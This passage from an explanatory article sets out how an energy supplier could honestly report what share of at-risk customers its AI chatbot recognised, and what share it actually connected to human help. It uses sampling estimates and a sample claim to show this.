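A safety claim needs separate figures for flagging and referral because chatbots that are good at spotting distress often fail to refer people to help, as Nix (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*.

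The number of users at risk is the hardest figure to get. Suppose the supplier's 1,000 were among 50,000 customers who used the chat. If staff read 1,000 random conversations that the system hadn't flagged, they would expect to find about two of the 100 customers it missed. Finding two would be consistent with anything from about 12 to 350 missed customers. The supplier would do better to read more of the conversations where risk is likely, such as those with customers who missed two payments after years of paying on time, and adjust its estimate for the uneven sampling. If it can't produce a reasonable estimate, it should give its results as a share of flagged customers and say that it doesn't know how many it missed.

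Some ways of connecting users to a person are hard to count as "got through". In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional ChatGPT feature called Trusted Contact, which is meant to connect users who are struggling with suicidal thoughts to someone they have chosen. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis. A company with a feature like this should report how many users have set it up and how many of their contacts got in touch, because offering the feature doesn't show that it has connected anyone.

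A higher human-reach rate isn't always better, since some people turn to an AI because they don't want to talk to a person. The company should also report how many users asked for a person, how many were offered one, and how many declined. If 600 of the 630 customers who stayed with the specialist had turned down a call from staff, the 21.6% would mostly reflect customers' choices.

For Joan's supplier, a fair claim could read:

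> We estimate that 1,000 customers who used our chat this year were at risk of serious harm. Our AI recognised 900 of them and missed about 100. We estimated the number missed by having staff read a sample of the other conversations. The AI passed 700 customers to a specialist AI agent, which can block a disconnection for 14 days. Our duty manager is responsible for that agent's cases. We tried to connect 270 customers to a member of staff, including 70 whom the specialist agent had passed on, and 216 got through.

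If a website has room for only a line or two, the claim could read: "Our AI recognised about 90% of customers at risk. About 22% reached a member of staff." This keeps the 90% from the original sentence but makes clear that it isn't the share who spoke to a person.

A supplier that published this would look worse than a competitor that advertised "90% escalated", even if it treated its customers better, so few companies will do it voluntarily. Regulators such as Ofgem could remove the disadvantage by requiring every supplier to publish the same figures with the same definitions. Until then, businesses that buy AI agents can ask vendors how many of their "escalated" users spoke to a person.
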